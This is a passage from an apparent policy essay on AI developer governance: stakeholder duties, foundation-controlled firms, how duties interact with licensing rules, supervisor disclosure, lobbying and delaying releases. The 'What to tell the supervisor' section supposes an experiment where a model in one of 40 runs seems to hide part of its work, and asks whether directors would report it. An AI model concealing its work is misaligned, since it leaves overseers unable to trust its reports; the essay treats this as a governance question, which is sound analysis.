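In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) examined the promise chief executives made in 2019 to serve all their companies' stakeholders. Most of the executives they surveyed had not asked their boards about it, before or after signing. Most of the signatory companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first, even when revised in the following year. They conclude that the promise was largely for show, and that executives have strong incentives not to protect other groups beyond what helps shareholders.

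Bebchuk and Tallarita also doubt that the wording of a duty matters much. Connecticut once required directors to consider the interests of groups other than shareholders, then amended its law in 2010 to make this optional. They see little practical difference between the two versions, because courts defer to the board's judgement in either case.

A licence could do more by changing who chooses the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe Danish companies controlled by nonprofit foundations, whose boards choose their own successors and don't answer to outside shareholders. Studies generally find that these companies perform as well financially as comparable ordinary companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social performance is scarcer, but it suggests that they do at least as well. Some of the stability may come from foundations choosing steadier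 businesses to begin with, and a Danish brewer doesn't face competition like the race between AI laboratories. Even so, the studies suggest that a company can survive without outside shareholders in charge. But a foundation could also control a reckless company, and its directors would then be very hard to remove.

### Whether duties and rules weaken each other

The model adds the penalty to the directors' concern as if neither affected the other, but critics think a wider duty can displace rules. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that such a duty raises false hopes that companies will voluntarily protect people, which would "impede or delay reforms" that could protect them. An Annenberg survey reported by Hendrix found that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. If developers' promises to serve humanity reassured enough of those people, Congress would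 feel less pressure to act.

Some business advisers have openly hoped for this. A footnote in Kovvali's *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (2023) quotes the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton, who argued that governance laws like Senator Warren's are "unnecessary if companies and investors embrace stakeholder capitalism". Khan, who has endorsed Jayapal's charter, once worried about a similar effect. In 2019 she and David Pozen suspected that a plan to make companies such as Meta use people's data in those people's interests "would tend to cannibalize rather than complement procompetition reforms". Jayapal's charter avoids that particular objection by including its own competition rules.

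McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could make this trade deliberately, by giving companies with better governance more freedom in designing safety tests or by checking their tests less often. Suppose that in the model a purpose licence earns both developers lighter inspection, which cuts the chance of a fine from 10 percent to 7 percent. The expected fine then drops from 1 to 0.7 and the total from 2.2 to 1.9, so both developers go back to being fast. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that the greatest risk of unusual governance may be that it gives regulators a false sense of security.

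Rules can also weaken duties if directors treat compliance as all they owe. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres start fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the fine as a price. A licence that a company can lose is very different from a small fine, but a developer's directors might also feel that passing a test had settled the moral question. If that halved the weight they gave to public harm, the model's total would fall to 1.6.

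Kovvali argues that reformers don't have to choose between changing companies from within and regulating them from outside. He sees nothing that prevents a legislature from doing both, and thinks campaigners are too cynical to give up an achievable law for a vague promise. Outside rules can also make a company's internal duties cheaper to follow. For example, a company whose workers have real power on the board would lose less business to rivals if a federal minimum wage stopped those rivals from underpaying their own workers.

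He takes seriously the possibility that leading companies would improve just enough to avoid the scandals that produce new laws. He answers that this could happen only if the internal reform had actually improved their behaviour, and that the public might also come to expect more and be angrier at failures. This answer is less reassuring for AI, because slightly better behaviour could prevent the small accidents that prompt legislation and still leave a catastrophe possible.

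Gatti and Ondersma reply to Kovvali in *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform* (2023) and defend their earlier warning that changing corporate law would obstruct outside regulation. In *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), they concede that internal reform is easier to achieve. But they deny that it could ever achieve what labour, environmental, competition and tax law does, and see no reason to accept it as a substitute.

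Much of this dispute concerns changing companies' purpose without changing the rules. A licensing law would enact the rules and the duty together, so the duty could not delay the rules' passage. The duty could still weaken oversight later, when a well-governed developer asked for fewer inspections or the agency asked for a bigger budget. Under ARI's framework, standards would never fall below a level already set, which is a useful safeguard. A licensing law could add that good governance never exempts a developer from testing, but neither safeguard would stop Congress from cutting the inspectors' budget.

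### What to tell the supervisor

Operating rules leave a company's board much discretion over what to tell the supervisor, what to lobby for, and whether to delay a lawful release. These decisions therefore test whether a licence has changed the company's purpose.

Suppose a developer's researchers run an experiment 40 times, and in one run the model seems to hide part of its work. The licence requires the company to report confirmed results and actual incidents, and this run is neither. Under a rules-only licence, the directors can lawfully say nothing. Under an accountability licence, the responsible executive might report the run to protect herself, or might prefer that nobody record it. Directors with a duty to the public would have to ask whether the supervisor could use the information to protect people.

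A broader disclosure rule could settle much of this. British financial firms must tell their regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and senior managers personally have a similar duty. An AI licence could impose both duties, though a developer and its regulator might still disagree about whether one odd result in 40 was worth reporting.

Shareholders can do little about this decision, because they usually don't know what a company tells its supervisor in private. After a stock-market listing, they could sue if the company had misled them and the share price fell when the truth came out, but such a lawsuit protects only people who bought shares. According to the Common Dreams article, the risk warnings in Anthropic's draft prospectus may or may not protect the company from its shareholders, but they do nothing for the public.

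### What to lobby for

Developers also influence the rules that bind them. Kovvali argues that if directors may consider only shareholders, companies will generally use their political power to defeat regulation. In the two-developer model, however, even a purely profit-seeking board should support a rule that binds both companies, because each earns 6 when a rule makes both careful and at most 4 when both are fast. A company would earn 8 if it alone were exempt, while its careful rival earned 2, so its most profitable course would be to lobby publicly for the rule and privately for an exemption.

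OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for representative government, rather than companies acting alone, to decide how society manages frontier risks. A board committed to that principle would have to oppose an exemption that helped only OpenAI. A licence could hardly forbid OpenAI from seeking one, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but it could require developers to publish their positions on AI bills, including any amendments they propose. This requirement would be a modest gain and hard to enact. Kovvali notes that corporate lobbyists have repeatedly defeated attempts in Congress to make companies disclose their political spending.

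Shareholders of a listed company have more influence here. ExxonMobil publicly supported the Paris Agreement but couldn't explain how its lobbying fitted that commitment. According to Kovvali, this helped persuade large institutional investors to vote to replace some of its directors in 2021. Exxon's poor financial returns had also angered investors, so the case doesn't show that they would punish a profitable company for hypocrisy. Large funds that own shares in most companies would have more reason to punish hypocrisy at an AI developer.

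### Whether to delay a lawful release

Directors face their hardest decision when a model has passed every required test but the safety team is still uneasy. The business judgment rule lets the directors delay release under any of the three licences, but only a purpose licence would require them to weigh the danger to people outside the company even after it had met the rules.

Anthropic reportedly has computing commitments it can't cancel, which average about $41 billion a year over the decade, or $800 million a week, and it would owe this money even if it delayed a release. Existing customers would still use much of that capacity during a delay, so waiting would cost less than the full amount. But the prospectus reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Investors who bought shares on that understanding would probably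 see a long delay as a failure.

Impatient investors could sell their shares, which would lower the share price and make it harder to raise money for the next model. They could also vote for directors who promised to move faster, if they had enough votes. At Meta and Alphabet the founders control a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't force the company to hurry or to wait. Anthropic has a trust whose purpose is to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. With that majority in place, investors couldn't replace the board by themselves.

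A listing also makes it easier for cautious shareholders to sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose. Before a listing, Delaware requires them to hold 2 percent of the shares, which would cost $32 billion at a valuation of $1.6 trillion. Afterwards, $2 million worth is enough, so a charitable foundation could bring the case. It would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had struck the balance in bad faith or with a conflict of interest, and by then the model would probably be on sale.
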